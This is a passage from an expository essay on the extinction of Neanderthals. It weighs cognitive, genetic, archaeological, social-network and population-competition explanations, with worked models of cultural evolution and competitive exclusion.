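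Critics tested the idea on 18 living primate species and found that species with larger eye sockets live in larger groups, the opposite of what the argument seems to need. Dunbar, Pearce and Stringer (2016) replied that the critique contained errors and misconceptions. Kochiyama and colleagues did find that the occipital region, which handles vision, was larger in their Neanderthals than in the early modern humans. The last step of the argument is the weakest, because nobody knows which parts of a Neanderthal brain handled social thinking or how much tissue that thinking needed.

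### TKTL1, NOVA1 and ADSL

If the advantage was inherited, it should have left some trace in DNA. *A humanized NOVA1 splicing factor alters mouse vocal communications* (Tajima, Vargas and colleagues, 2025) refers to 61 protein changes that all or nearly all living people carry and that Neanderthals and Denisovans apparently lacked. Other changes are in the DNA that controls when genes are active. The best-known "language gene", FOXP2, is no longer a good candidate, since Neanderthals had the same two distinctive changes in its protein as living people.

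TKTL1 became the most prominent candidate in 2022. The protein differs by one amino acid, which is arginine in modern humans and lysine in Neanderthals. Researchers at the Max Planck Institute of Molecular Cell Biology and Genetics in Dresden put each version into the developing brains of mouse embryos, as described in the institute's *Modern humans generate more brain neurons than Neandertals*. The modern version increased the number of basal radial glia, cells that produce neurons, and the embryos developed more neurons. The Neanderthal version did not have this effect. The researchers then grew organoids, small pieces of brain-like tissue, from human stem cells. When they changed the arginine to lysine, the organoids produced fewer neurons. TKTL1 is most active in the frontal lobe of the fetal brain, so the team concluded that modern humans had more neurons there than Neanderthals.

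Herai, Semendeferi and Muotri (2023), in *Comment on Human TKTL1 implies greater neurogenesis in frontal neocortex*, pointed out that some living people carry the supposedly Neanderthal version of TKTL1. Tajima and colleagues put the share at between 0.03 and 0.2 per cent, which would be 2 to 16 million people worldwide. These people have no obvious symptoms. Pinson, Maricic and colleagues (2023) answered that this was already known. They called it "another question" whether extra neurons in the developing brain have consequences for the adult brain, but the cognitive explanation depends on the answer.

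NOVA1 is a protein that helps determine how neurons edit the RNA copied from their genes. The modern human version also differs from the archaic one by one amino acid. *Brain organoids and genome editing* reports that the archaic version slowed neural development in organoids and changed the shape of their surface. A second team using different stem cells did not see these effects. Tajima and colleagues therefore put the modern version into mice. The mice developed normally and called about as often as other mice, but a larger share of the pups' calls had sudden jumps in pitch at high frequencies, and the high-pitched calls of courting males varied more in pitch.

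The team suggests that the change may have contributed to spoken language. However, mother mice showed no preference between recordings of the two kinds of call. Mouse calls are also largely innate, while a child has to learn to speak, so it is hard to draw conclusions about speech from them. The altered mice did about as well as ordinary mice in a maze test of spatial working memory. Tajima and colleagues also think the change spread before the earliest split between living populations, about 200,000 years ago, which would make it too old to be the sudden late mutation that Klein proposed.

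ADSL is an enzyme that cells use to make purines, which are components of DNA and of the molecules that carry energy. *Reduced purine biosynthesis in humans after their divergence from Neandertals* showed in mice and human cells that the modern human version lowers purine production. To look for effects on behaviour, Ju, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *The activity and expression of adenylosuccinate lyase were reduced*, housed mice with and without the modern version together and gradually cut the hours when water was available. With water available for only three hours a night, females with the modern version made 1.8 times as many of the first five visits to the water as ordinary females. When only one corner of the cage had water, they made 2.8 times as many of the first 20. Males showed no difference.

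The mice with the modern version learned to use the water devices at the same speed as the others, and they were no more likely to win when two mice met in a narrow tube. The genetic evidence from living people even suggests a disadvantage. Lower ADSL activity raises the level of a substance called S-Ado in the fluid around the brain, and genetic variants that raise that level are associated with slightly lower intelligence scores. Ju and colleagues warn that the results in mice do not translate directly to humans, and that a gene's effects depend on the other genes around it and on a person's surroundings.

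Experiments like these can show that a genetic change affects cells or animals, but they cannot measure how it affects human thinking. An organoid resembles part of an early fetal brain, but it has no eyes or ears and does not learn, and later growth in a real brain might cancel out an early surplus of cells. A mouse with one human amino acid is otherwise still a mouse, so a change that helped people to speak would have no speech to affect. Single genes can mislead even in people. According to National Geographic's *The Surprising Upside of Having a Little Neanderthal DNA* (2026), one variant inherited from Neanderthals is associated with smaller occipital lobes in living people, yet Neanderthals had larger ones. Ju and colleagues recommend changing several related genes at once, which would be closer to the difference between the populations.

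### What Neanderthals did

Neanderthal sites offer more direct evidence, though they show only what people did, which may be less than they could do. Some archaeologists used to doubt that Neanderthals could make fire, because in a few French caves traces of fire become rare in cold periods, when people would have needed it most. In December 2025 a team led by the British Museum reported much older evidence of fire-making, from about 400,000 years ago, at Barnham in Suffolk. They found a patch of baked earth, handaxes cracked by heat and two pieces of iron pyrite, which gives sparks when struck with flint. Pyrite is rare in that area, so somebody probably brought it there. No human bones survive at Barnham, but the team thinks the fire-makers were early Neanderthals.

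Another group reported in 2025 that Neanderthals at Neumark-Nord in Germany processed bones for fat on a large scale about 125,000 years ago. The Neanderthals broke up the bones of at least 172 large animals beside a lake and probably heated the fragments in water to release the grease. They would have had to collect carcass parts in one place and put a lot of work into food that was not ready to eat.

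Neanderthals also glued stone tools to handles with tar made from birch bark. Archaeologists once took this as proof of elaborate planning, because they thought making the tar required heating the bark with very little air. In 2019, experimenters showed that people can scrape usable tar off stones next to burning bark. But a chemical study of two pieces from Königsaue in Germany, published in 2023, suggested that their makers had used the harder, low-air method, probably underground. Wynn and Coolidge could accept this as another expert routine, learned over years, but that would not clearly explain how anyone invented the routine without dealing with an unfamiliar problem.

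A 2026 discovery is harder to explain as routine. *Earliest evidence for invasive mitigation of dental caries by Neanderthals* describes a decayed molar from Chagyrskaya Cave in Siberia. Someone had drilled into the tooth with a rotating tool, deeply enough to expose the pulp. Destroying the nerve could have ended the pain. The researchers regard the technique as more advanced than the scraping on a tooth from Ripari Villabruna in Italy, which came from a modern human who lived tens of thousands of years later. They cannot tell whether the person drilling meant to remove so much of the tooth or did so because the tool was poor and the material soft.

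The evidence that Neanderthals used symbols is more disputed. They certainly used pigments, but ochre also has practical uses, such as preparing hides. Pieces of ochre from Crimea, described in 2025, make a practical explanation less likely in at least one case. Someone had worn down the point of one yellow piece and sharpened it again, like a crayon. At Krapina in Croatia, about 130,000 years ago, Neanderthals collected eagle talons. Cut marks and polish suggest that they wore them as jewellery. Both finds predate the first known modern humans in their regions, so their makers are less uncertain than those of the Châtelperronian ornaments.

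The most ambitious claim is that Neanderthals painted caves. In 2018 a team dated thin mineral crusts over red marks in three Spanish caves, including a hand stencil at Maltravieso, and reported that the marks were at least 64,000 years old. Water carries uranium into such a crust but hardly any thorium, so the thorium that builds up as the uranium decays gives the crust's age, and any paint underneath must be older. Critics replied that water can later wash uranium out of a crust, which makes it look too old, and that some of the dated crusts may not have covered the paint. Without those dates, modern humans could have made the marks.

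The engraved lines at La Roche-Cotard in France are a safer example. People drew their fingers across the soft cave wall in organised patterns, and sediment sealed the entrance at least 57,000 years ago. Archaeologists have found only Mousterian tools there. The lines are deliberate, although nobody knows if they meant anything.

Supporters of a cognitive difference can fairly say that this is not much for a population that lasted more than 300,000 years. Neanderthals left no generally accepted picture of an animal or person, while modern humans in Europe were carving figures and making flutes within a few thousand years of the Neanderthals' disappearance. But modern humans also left almost no art for 200,000 years, most of their history, and if that does not show they were incapable of it, the same gap cannot show that Neanderthals were. Archaeologists have also repeatedly claimed that Neanderthals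 could not do something and then found evidence that they did.

### How small a difference could matter

In 2014 the archaeologists Paola Villa and Wil Roebroeks reviewed the main deficits that others had attributed to Neanderthals, in language, hunting, weapons, diet and the capacity to innovate. Vence reported in *Not So Different* that they found little archaeological evidence that modern humans were superior. Much of their argument concerned the choice of comparison, because many earlier claims relied on comparing Neanderthals with modern humans who lived in Europe after them. When Villa and Roebroeks compared Neanderthals with modern humans living in Africa at the same time, most of the supposed differences shrank or disappeared. They concluded that Neanderthals had no deficit large enough to explain their extinction.

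Naomichi Ogihara, who worked on the 2018 brain reconstructions, accepts that interbreeding played a part but does not think a large cognitive deficit is needed to explain why Neanderthals were replaced. He told Cottier that even a small average difference in cognition or behaviour could matter over many generations. Archaeologists might never detect such a difference, since a group that hunts slightly better leaves much the same tools and bones behind.

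According to Live Science's *Neanderthals' brains weren't to blame for their demise, new study suggests*, Schoenemann and colleagues doubt this because Neanderthals disappeared fairly soon after modern humans arrived. But there was probably enough time. An overlap of 5,000 years is about 200 generations. If two populations start out equal and one grows 1 per cent faster per generation, it will be about seven times as large by the end. If it grows 0.1 per cent faster, it will be only about 20 per cent larger. Nobody knows whether a gap of 0.14 standard deviations would have given modern humans either growth advantage, or any at all.

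Ogihara's argument therefore allows for the cognitive explanation but gives little reason to prefer it. Slightly warmer clothing or slightly shorter gaps between births could have produced the same advantage. A large inherited difference in intelligence now looks unlikely, given how much Neanderthals could do. A small one is quite possible, but no existing evidence shows that it decided the outcome.

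Researchers could test part of the claim in living people by comparing the frontal lobes and test scores of people who carry the archaic TKTL1 variant with those of siblings who lack it. If a large study found no difference, it would rule out TKTL1 as an explanation. The same test is not practical for the other two genes because almost everyone has the modern variants. Tajima and colleagues found only six exceptions to the modern NOVA1 variant in about 650,000 human sequences, and Ju and colleagues mention a single carrier of the archaic ADSL variant among 1.6 million genomes.

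A snare or an animal carving securely dated to before modern humans reached the region would count heavily against Wynn, Coolidge and Mithen. Support for their view would have to come from places where Neanderthals and modern humans lived in similar numbers and surroundings. If modern humans there kept inventing things that Neanderthals never took up in the same length of time, an inherited difference would become a much better explanation. Southwest Asia around 100,000 years ago comes closest to such a comparison, and there the two populations made similar tools and both buried some of their dead. Klein could answer, however, that modern humans had not yet gained the abilities that mattered.

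## The case for larger social networks

Modern humans may instead have done better because each of them had more people to learn from, trade with and ask for help. This explanation doesn't require either population to have had better brains, and it implies that a modern human child adopted by Neanderthals would have lost the advantage.

Distant friends are most useful in a bad year. Suppose food fails in each valley one year in ten, independently of the others. A family with partners in two other valleys who will take it in would then go hungry about once in a thousand years, instead of once in ten. Neighbouring valleys usually have similar weather, so more distant partners are more useful. The anthropologist Polly Wiessner described such a system among the Ju/'hoansi, hunter-gatherers of the Kalahari. They exchanged gifts, including ostrich-eggshell beads, with partners up to about 200 kilometres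 away, and stayed with them when food ran short at home. The archaeologist Ariane Burke, quoted in ScienceAlert, calls such networks a "safety net".

Networks may also have affected how much people knew. Most human technology depends on cumulative culture, meaning skills and knowledge that build up over generations beyond what one person could invent. People can also lose these skills.

### How many learners a skill needs

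Henrich (2004), in *Demography and Cultural Evolution*, modelled what happens when everyone in a population tries to copy its most skilled member. Most learners end up worse than that person, but a few do better through luck or experiment. With more learners, the best of them is likely to be better, and the next generation copies that person. The average skill changes in each generation by

Δz = −α + β × (0.577 + ln N)

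Here z is the average skill and N is the number of learners who share information. The typical copy falls short of the original by α, and β measures how much the copies vary. The number 0.577 is a constant that comes from the mathematical distribution Henrich chose for copying errors. Skill rises only if N is greater than

N* = e^(α/β − 0.577)

For a difficult skill with an α of 8 and a β of 1, the threshold is about 1,670 learners. If 4,000 people all share information, their average skill rises by 0.87 per generation, but if they are split into four isolated populations of 1,000, it falls by 0.52 in each. An easier skill with an α of 6 needs only about 230 learners, so it would improve in both cases. Isolated populations should therefore keep their simple tools and lose the ones that are hardest to make.

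N can be much larger than the local group if people meet members of other groups often enough to learn from them. Henrich suggested that differences in group size and sociability might explain why Neanderthals and modern humans made different tools, even if they had the same inherited ability.

### Density and migration

*Late Pleistocene Demography and the Appearance of Modern Human Behavior* (Powell, Shennan and Thomas, 2009) extended the model to many small groups spread across a landscape, with people moving between them. In simulations lasting 100 generations, adding groups beyond about 50 made little difference to the average skill, but more contact between groups still raised it. When one half of the landscape had ten times the density of groups, people in the denser half stayed more skilled, even though migrants could cross between the halves.

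The team used this result to explain why ornaments, art and complex tools became common at different times in different regions. From mitochondrial DNA, they estimated that Europe had an effective population of about 2,900 at 45 ka, or one person per 3,000 square kilometres. They took this density as the threshold for these objects to become common. Sub-Saharan Africa reached it at about 101 ka, roughly ten thousand years before many of them begin to appear there.

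The match is poor elsewhere. Southern Asia reached the same density at about 52 ka, more than 20,000 years before the archaeological change. The population estimates also show no decline in Africa that would explain why many of the new objects disappeared there between about 70 and 40 ka. The European figure could be anywhere from 280 to 15,900, so even the African match may be chance. *Population size does not explain past changes in cultural complexity* (Vaesen, Collard and colleagues, 2016) adds that a later genetic study puts the European change at a time when the population was unusually small.

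Contact can also help people invent things. In *Greater than the sum of its parts*, Creanza, Kolodny and Feldman (2017) simulated populations that could combine any two major inventions into a new tool, so a newcomer with unfamiliar tools set off a burst of invention. A single population of 50 people ended up with about 40,000 tools, but only about 8,000 when it was split into two isolated halves. These totals are unrealistic because the simulation treats every combination as useful, but they show why two groups in contact can invent more than twice as much as one alone.

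Experiments give the idea some support. In 2013 Maxime Derex and colleagues had groups of 2 to 16 people design virtual arrowheads and fishing nets in a computer game. The larger groups were better at preserving the more complicated design. But more contact is not always better. Creanza and colleagues cite another experiment in which groups that first worked separately and then pooled their knowledge found combinations that fully connected groups missed.

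### Tasmania and tests on other toolkits

Henrich built his model to explain the history of Tasmania, which rising seas cut off from Australia between 12,000 and 10,000 years ago. When Europeans arrived, the Tasmanians had about 24 kinds of tool, while Aboriginal people across the strait had most of these and hundreds more. Tasmanian bone tools became rarer from about 8,000 years ago and had disappeared by about 3,500 years ago. Henrich argued that isolation had left too few learners to maintain the hardest skills. The cold climate is a poor explanation, because Tierra del Fuego is colder and the people there had bows, nets and barbed spears. They also had regular contact with larger populations to the north.

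Vaesen and colleagues reply that bone points are the only artefact the Tasmanians are known to have given up. The other missing tools may never have reached the island. Bone points were also easy to make, by breaking a long bone and rubbing the end on a rough surface. The Tasmanians kept making woven baskets and bark canoes, which are harder to make and so should have disappeared first under Henrich's model. This is a serious problem for his use of Tasmania as an example. In *Understanding cumulative cultural evolution*, Henrich, Boyd and colleagues left the Tasmanian evidence for a separate paper and said that little in the theory depends on it.

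The two sides also disagree about how people learn. Vaesen and colleagues point out that children in small societies learn many skills from their parents. If everyone learned only from a parent, population size would not affect skill. But Henrich's original paper had already covered the case where people mostly copy their parents. If they copy the most skilled person only a tenth of the time, skill changes a tenth as fast, but the threshold N* stays the same. Henrich and colleagues cite the Aka of central Africa, who learn from great hunters as well as from their parents. The objection therefore applies only to populations where people almost never learn from skilled outsiders.

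Comparisons of real toolkits are harder to dismiss. Vaesen and colleagues found eight studies that tested population size alongside at least one other possible cause of complex tools. Only two found that larger populations had more complex tools, and both were of people who farmed or produced food in similar ways. Four of the others found a link only with environmental risk, such as the danger of running out of food.

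Henrich and colleagues reply that these studies counted only the members of each society, when they should have counted everyone who shared information, including people in neighbouring societies. That is a fair reading of the model, but it makes the model difficult to test on Neanderthals, because nobody can know who learned from whom 45,000 years ago.

### How far stone and shells travelled

Archaeologists can trace some stone and shells to their sources, which gives indirect evidence of ancient contacts. Creanza and colleagues write that people moved objects more than 100 kilometres only occasionally in the Middle Palaeolithic, the period of the Mousterian, but regularly in the Upper Palaeolithic that followed. The archaeologist Jean-Michel Geneste found that most of the stone at Mousterian sites in southwestern France came from within about 5 kilometres, and usually less than 5 per cent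 came from more than 30 kilometres away.

Neanderthals sometimes moved things much further. Some of the flint at Champ Grand, a Mousterian site in central France, came from as far as 250 kilometres away. Neanderthals at Fumane Cave in Italy left a fossil shell, stained with red ochre, that came from more than 100 kilometres away. But before 40 ka, Upper Palaeolithic people at Kostenki, on the Don river in Russia, had shells from more than 500 kilometres away.

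These distances are weak evidence of social ties. A person who walks 20 kilometres a day covers 100 kilometres in five days, so one owner could have carried a flint tool that far. Much of the distant stone at the French Mousterian sites arrived as finished tools or ready-made flakes, as one would expect if people carried it for their own use. Hunters who follow herds across open country may also travel further when there are fewer people, so longer distances could even mean a sparser population.

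Shell ornaments are better evidence of ties between groups than flint, because hunters do not need to carry them as equipment. Most hunters also would not travel 500 kilometres in their ordinary work. Even so, a migrating group could have brought the shells from its old home. Goods moving in both directions between two regions at the same time would be more convincing, since a single migration would not produce that pattern. Some ties would leave no objects behind, such as sharing news about herds or finding marriage partners in neighbouring groups.

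If contact did increase, the increase could have caused the new technology or resulted from it. Better clothing and weapons might have let people travel further and meet more strangers. Greenbaum, Friesem and colleagues note in *Was inter-population connectivity of Neanderthals and modern humans the driver* (2019) that archaeologists have failed to trace the transition to any one industry that spread across the human range. That is easier to explain if many populations changed as contact among them grew, but it does not show whether the contact or the technology came first.

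### The people buried at Sunghir

DNA can give some evidence of who lived together. At Sunghir, east of Moscow, people buried a man and two boys about 34,000 years ago with thousands of mammoth-ivory beads. The boys lay head to head in one grave, with part of another adult's thigh bone beside one of them. Genomes published by Martin Sikora and colleagues in 2017 showed that no two of the four people were more closely related than second cousins.

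A small group whose members mostly chose partners from within it would soon consist of close relatives. The Sunghir genomes show little sign of recent inbreeding, although the effective population was only a few hundred. Sikora and colleagues concluded that these people lived in small groups that exchanged partners within a wider network, as many recent hunter-gatherers do. The Altai Neanderthals, by contrast, seem to have lived in much smaller and more isolated communities.

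But Sunghir dates from about 6,000 years after the Neanderthals disappeared, so it cannot show how modern humans lived when the two populations met. The rich graves suggest that the dead may have been unusual people, and groups may have gathered from some distance to bury them. The Siberian modern human from 45,000 years ago is closer in time, and his DNA also pointed to a larger group than those of the Altai Neanderthals, but he is only one person.

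### How a small group could overtake a larger one

Modern humans were probably few when they first reached Europe, so at first their local networks may have been no larger than those of the Neanderthals. Gilpin, Feldman and Aoki (2016), in *An ecocultural model predicts Neanderthal extinction through competition with modern humans*, looked at whether a small group with more culture could still displace a larger one if both had the same mental abilities. They started from a standard ecological model of two competing populations. In a simple form, the Neanderthals' growth rate per person is

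r × (1 − (N₁ + b × N₂) / M₁)

Here r is the growth rate when food is plentiful, N₁ and N₂ are the numbers of Neanderthals and modern humans, and M₁ is the number of Neanderthals the region can support. The coefficient b measures how strongly one more modern human competes with Neanderthals, relative to one more Neanderthal. Modern humans have a matching equation with their own limit, M₂. The limits are fixed in the ordinary version, but Gilpin and colleagues made them depend on culture. More people produce more innovations, which allow the region to feed more people.

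Suppose a region can support 1,000 Neanderthals or 3,000 modern humans, who have better techniques, and that b is 0.5 in both directions. If 200 modern humans arrive when the region already has 1,000 Neanderthals, the Neanderthals are over their limit and begin to decline. The modern humans are far below their limit, so they multiply. Once there are 2,000 of them, the region can no longer support any Neanderthals.

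This example assumes that the newcomers keep their techniques while they are few, but in the full model they may lose them because their population is small. Gilpin and colleagues found that modern humans were more likely to win if populations grew faster than culture changed, which would give a small group time to multiply before it lost its skills.

The feedback can also create a lasting difference between populations with equal abilities. Wakano, Gilpin and colleagues (2018), in *Ecocultural range-expansion scenarios for the replacement or assimilation of Neanderthals*, explain that a population can settle either at a large size with many skills or at a small size with few. Which state it reaches may depend on accidents of history. They also suggest that recent hunter-gatherers could all be near the same state, which would explain why a survey of them found no link between population size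 and number of tool types.

When Wakano and colleagues added geography to the model, modern humans could spread in two waves. The first was sparse, had few skilled people and lived alongside the Neanderthals. The second was more skilled and could replace the Neanderthals. This fits the early dates from Ranis and Bacho Kiro, where modern humans lived thousands of years before Neanderthals disappeared from Europe. But the model shows only that such a history is possible, because nobody has measured how many people either population's skills could support.

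It also leaves out interbreeding and any copying between the two populations. This is a large omission for an explanation based on knowledge, because Neanderthals who met modern humans could have joined their networks and learned from them. The two populations had children together, so at least some of them had close contact. The Châtelperronian ornaments may be an example of Neanderthals copying a modern human idea. Supporters of the network explanation therefore need to explain why Neanderthals learned too little to survive, perhaps because meetings were rare or the two populations could not understand each other.

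## The case for numbers and competition

Modern humans may have replaced Neanderthals through numbers alone, without better minds or wider networks. On this view, the two groups hunted the same animals and wanted the same shelters. Modern humans arrived in large numbers, or their numbers grew slightly faster, and as they filled each valley, Neanderthals could no longer make a living there. Even without any attacks, Neanderthal hunters would have come home with less food, more of their children would have died, and their groups would have shrunk until none were left.

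Supporters of this view have to show that the two populations depended on the same resources and that modern humans could sustain higher numbers, but they don't have to establish why modern humans could do so. One possible reason is that Neanderthals were more heavily built. Andrew Froehle and Steven Churchill estimated in 2009 that Neanderthals needed roughly 100 to 350 more kilocalories a day than modern humans in a similar climate. If so, the same herds would have fed a few per cent more modern humans than Neanderthals.

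### When one population excludes another

Ecologists describe competition with a pair of equations named after Alfred Lotka and Vito Volterra, who worked on them in the 1920s and 1930s. Gilpin and colleagues built their model of culture on the same equations. With fixed limits, they are

Change in N₁ = r₁ × N₁ × (1 − (N₁ + b × N₂) / M₁)

Change in N₂ = r₂ × N₂ × (1 − (N₂ + c × N₁) / M₂)

As before, N₁ and N₂ are the numbers of Neanderthals and modern humans, M₁ and M₂ are the numbers of each that the region could support without the other, and b measures how strongly modern humans compete with Neanderthals. Similarly, c measures how strongly Neanderthals compete with modern humans, and r₁ and r₂ are the two populations' growth rates when food is plentiful. Both b and c are 1 if the populations need exactly the same things, and 0 if their needs don't overlap.

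To find out who survives, one can ask whether each population grows when it is rare. Suppose a region is full of Neanderthals, so that N₁ equals M₁, and a handful of modern humans arrive. Their growth rate per person is r₂ × (1 − c × M₁ / M₂), which is positive if M₂ is greater than c × M₁. By the same reasoning, a few Neanderthals in a region full of modern humans can recover only if M₁ is greater than b × M₂. Neanderthals therefore disappear, whatever the starting numbers, when

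M₂ > c × M₁ and M₁ < b × M₂

If b and c are both 1, this reduces to M₂ > M₁. The population that the region can support in larger numbers completely replaces the other, however small the difference. Ecologists call this competitive exclusion. Two populations limited by the same resources cannot coexist indefinitely unless their needs differ enough.

A modest difference in needs can keep both populations alive. Suppose a region can feed 1,000 Neanderthals or 1,050 modern humans. If their needs are identical, the Neanderthals die out. If b and c are 0.9, because each population eats some food that the other ignores, they settle at about 290 Neanderthals and 790 modern humans. The Neanderthals would then disappear only if the region could feed more than 1,111 modern humans.

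The size of the first wave of migrants usually makes no difference in these equations. It matters if b and c are large, for instance because groups drive each other away from good hunting grounds. Then neither population can grow when it is rare, so the one that already fills the region keeps it unless the newcomers arrive in large numbers. That would have favoured the Neanderthals, who were there first.

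The growth rates r₁ and r₂ do not appear in the conditions, so as long as the region stays full, faster breeding speeds up the result without changing which population wins. But hard winters and failed migrations of game would often have reduced both populations, and after each crisis the faster breeders would have refilled more of the empty land. The claim that modern humans won by growing slightly faster therefore depends on such crises being common, or on an advantage in births and deaths that persisted when food was short.

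### How small an edge is enough

Let s be the relative growth advantage of modern humans per generation. If s is 0.05, then for every 100 Neanderthals who replace themselves with 100 adult children, 100 modern humans leave 105. The ratio of modern humans to Neanderthals grows by a factor of about eˢ each generation. To go from 1 per cent of the total population to 99 per cent, the ratio has to rise from 1/99 to 99, a factor of 9,801. The time this takes is

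t = ln(9,801) / s ≈ 9.2 / s generations

With an s of 0.01, the change takes about 920 generations, or 23,000 years at 25 years per generation. That is more than three times the longest likely overlap in Europe, excluding the disputed tooth from Grotte Mandrin, so a 1 per cent advantage would have worked too slowly to cause the replacement alone. With an s of 0.05, the change takes about 184 generations, or 4,600 years. That is slightly less than the likely overlap of 5,000 to 7,000 years, so a 5 per cent advantage would have been enough.

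France and northern Spain are a harder case, because an overlap of 1,400 to 2,900 years there requires an s of between 0.08 and 0.16. If modern humans made up 10 per cent of the region's people soon after they arrived, instead of 1 per cent, the required s falls to between 0.06 and 0.12. The calculation also assumes that s stayed the same for thousands of years, through both cold and mild phases, which nobody can check.

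The best-known estimate of this kind makes the advantage modern humans needed seem smaller. In 1989 the archaeologist Ezra Zubrow modelled two interacting populations using life tables, which give the chance of dying at each age. In his model, Neanderthals died out within about 30 generations, or roughly a thousand years, when their mortality was about 2 per cent higher than that of modern humans.

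By the formula above, a 2 per cent advantage per generation would take about 460 generations to produce a takeover, and a takeover in 30 generations needs an s of about 0.3. This fits Zubrow's result only if the extra deaths recur throughout life. Two extra deaths per 100 people every year, for example, would kill about 40 per cent of a group over 25 years. Among recent hunter-gatherers, only about 1 or 2 per cent of young adults die each year, so that many extra deaths would be a severe handicap. Zubrow's result shows that replacement could be fast, but it only weakly supports the common claim that a tiny disadvantage would have doomed the Neanderthals.

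### Counting the two populations

The strongest claim about actual population size comes from southwestern France, which has one of the densest concentrations of sites in Europe. In 2011, Paul Mellars and Jennifer French compared the number of late Neanderthal and Aurignacian sites there, their area, and the amount of stone tools and animal bone left in them over a given time. All three measures were higher for the Aurignacian sites, and Mellars and French concluded that the modern human population was about ten times as large as the Neanderthal one.

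Mellars and French reached the tenfold figure by multiplying together the increases in their measures, none of which rose tenfold by itself. Multiplying the increases also multiplies any errors in them. For example, three 2.15-fold increases give a factor of about ten, but if each true increase were 1.5-fold, the factor would be 3.4.

Tamara Dogandžić and Shannon McPherron objected in 2013 that the measures do not track population reliably. The number of finished tools at a site depends on what people made and how often they resharpened it, so a change of industry can change the count even if the number of people stays the same. Older sites have also had more time to erode or collapse. Mellars and French defended their method, but doubt remains because they compared two very different toolkits. Their comparison also attributes the Châtelperronian to Neanderthals, which may not be right everywhere.

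A separate estimate makes the tenfold figure look too high. *Population dynamics and socio-spatial organization of the Aurignacian* estimates that about 1,500 people (range 900 to 3,800) lived in western and central Europe during the Aurignacian, about 440 of them in southwestern France. If that were ten times the number of Neanderthals, the region would have had only about 44 Neanderthals, or one or two bands. So few people could hardly have produced the region's late Neanderthal record over thousands of years. Either the increase was much smaller than tenfold, or the estimate of 440 is much too low.

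Absolute estimates disagree on which population was larger. *A simple analytical model for Neanderthal disappearance due to genetic dilution* cites a range of 5,000 to 70,000 for all Neanderthals, but its own model assumes there were a few thousand, at most a tenth of the number of modern humans. Even 5,000 Neanderthals would have outnumbered the estimated 1,500 Aurignacian people. However, the figures come from different methods and cover different areas and periods. Modern humans probably became more numerous than Neanderthals had been, at least in southwestern France, but nobody knows by how much.

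### Whether they needed the same things

The competitive explanation also depends on b and c being close to 1. Chemical traces of diet suggest that they were high in some places. A small share of the nitrogen in food is a heavier form, nitrogen-15. This share rises with each step up the food chain, so it is higher in the bones of meat-eaters than in those of their prey. In 2019 Christoph Wißing and colleagues compared late Neanderthals and early modern humans from caves in Belgium and found that both had eaten essentially the same diet of large plant-eating animals.

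Competition for prey can greatly reduce the number of predators an area can support. *Linking prey biomass and Neanderthal population in a challenging upland landscape* estimates how many Neanderthals could have lived in the upper Lozoya valley in central Spain, an area of about 435 square kilometres. On one estimate of the available prey, the valley could have fed about 148 Neanderthals if no other predators hunted there, but only 34 once the valley's other carnivores are included. Neanderthals had always lived with those carnivores, but modern humans would have been an additional competitor for already limited prey.

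Banks, d'Errico and colleagues (2008), in *Neanderthal Extinction by Competitive Exclusion*, combined dated sites with climate simulations to work out which environments Neanderthals and modern humans could use in cold and mild phases. The two populations used similar environments. In a mild phase, when the climate would not have forced Neanderthals to retreat, their range shrank towards the south as modern humans spread. The team concluded that competition had caused the retreat.

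More recent evidence against competition comes from *Spatial resilience and population replacement in Europe during MIS 3*, which models the best areas for Neanderthals and for Aurignacian people in warmer and colder phases. According to Ancient Origins' *Study Rules Out Climate and Competition as Sole Causes of Neanderthal Extinction*, the two overlapped in no more than 5 per cent of the habitat, which would have limited direct competition.

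That figure is hard to interpret because such maps are based on the places where archaeologists have found each population. If modern humans had already pushed Neanderthals out of the best land, the maps would show little overlap because competition had been strong. A small shared area could also be important if it included river crossings or valleys where herds gathered.

Competition also required the two populations to be in the same place at the same time. In Portugal, modern humans at Lapa do Picareiro may have lived near the last Neanderthals of the Gruta da Oliveira. *The early Aurignacian dispersal of modern humans into westernmost Eurasia* treats such an overlap as support for competitive exclusion. But if the youngest dates from Oliveira are wrong, no Neanderthal site in Portugal is later than about 42 ka, and the two populations may never have competed there. Across much of western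 Eurasia, layers with no human traces separate the last Neanderthals from the first modern humans. If the Neanderthals had already gone, modern humans could not have crowded them out, although an empty cave does not prove that the whole region was empty.

Even neighbours with the same diet may not compete. Recent hunter-gatherers often avoid one another, and *Inbreeding, Allee effects and stochasticity* cites this as a reason to doubt that Neanderthals and modern humans competed for the same habitats. On a thinly populated continent, a group could often have moved to the next valley. This would mostly have delayed exclusion, because the empty valleys would have run out as the modern human population grew.

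### Replacement by migration and chance

Competition can remove one population even if neither has any advantage. *A parsimonious neutral model suggests Neanderthal replacement was determined by migration* (Kolodny and Feldman, 2017) simulates Africa as one region and Europe and the Levant as another. Each region supports a fixed number of bands. Modern humans start in Africa and Neanderthals in Europe. At every step, a randomly chosen band dies out, and a copy of another band from the same region takes its territory. Species does not affect the choice. Occasionally, a band from Africa gets a chance to take an empty territory in Europe.

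If migration goes only one way, into Europe, modern humans are certain to replace Neanderthals there given enough time. The Neanderthal share of bands in Europe drifts up and down by chance. If modern humans in Europe die out, more arrive later, but there is nowhere for new Neanderthals to come from if they die out.

If Europe holds 100 bands and replacement happens by drift alone, a modern human band that establishes itself has about a 1 in 100 chance that its descendants will eventually fill the continent. On average, about a hundred bands would have to establish themselves before one founded a lasting population. The time to replacement grows roughly with the square of the number of bands, so drift is a plausible explanation only if Europe held few people.

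Kolodny and Feldman compared the speed of this process with the archaeological record. They assumed that the two populations coexisted for 12,000 years, counting the Levant as well as Europe. With 5,000 people living in bands of 50, the model could produce a replacement in that time if each territory changed hands at least once in about 500 years. The overlap in Europe alone was probably shorter. For drift to complete the replacement in 5,000 years, each territory would have had to change hands at least once in about 200 years, or 12 per cent of territories per generation.

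This rate is not absurd, since Kolodny and Feldman cite rates of 2 to 30 per cent for recent traditional societies. But those societies were mostly settled farmers in groups of hundreds or thousands, so they may be a poor guide to bands of 50 hunters.

Kolodny and Feldman also model a case in which Neanderthals can migrate to Africa. If bands in both regions are equally likely to migrate and Africa has more of them, modern humans are still more likely to win, and their odds are greater than the ratio of the two population sizes. This is because more migrants leave the larger population, and each has a better chance of taking over the smaller one. Modern humans therefore have an advantage from their numbers, even though the model gives no single band an advantage.

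The model's main weakness is that it assumes competition from the start. Any band can take any vacant territory in its region, so the two populations in effect have identical needs. If Neanderthals had some land or food that modern humans did not use, chance alone would have been less likely to eliminate the last of them. The model also leaves out interbreeding. Kolodny and Feldman present it as a null model, a baseline for testing other explanations, and it works well for that purpose. Researchers can no longer argue that modern humans must have been superior in some way just because they survived.

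### Models with real landscapes

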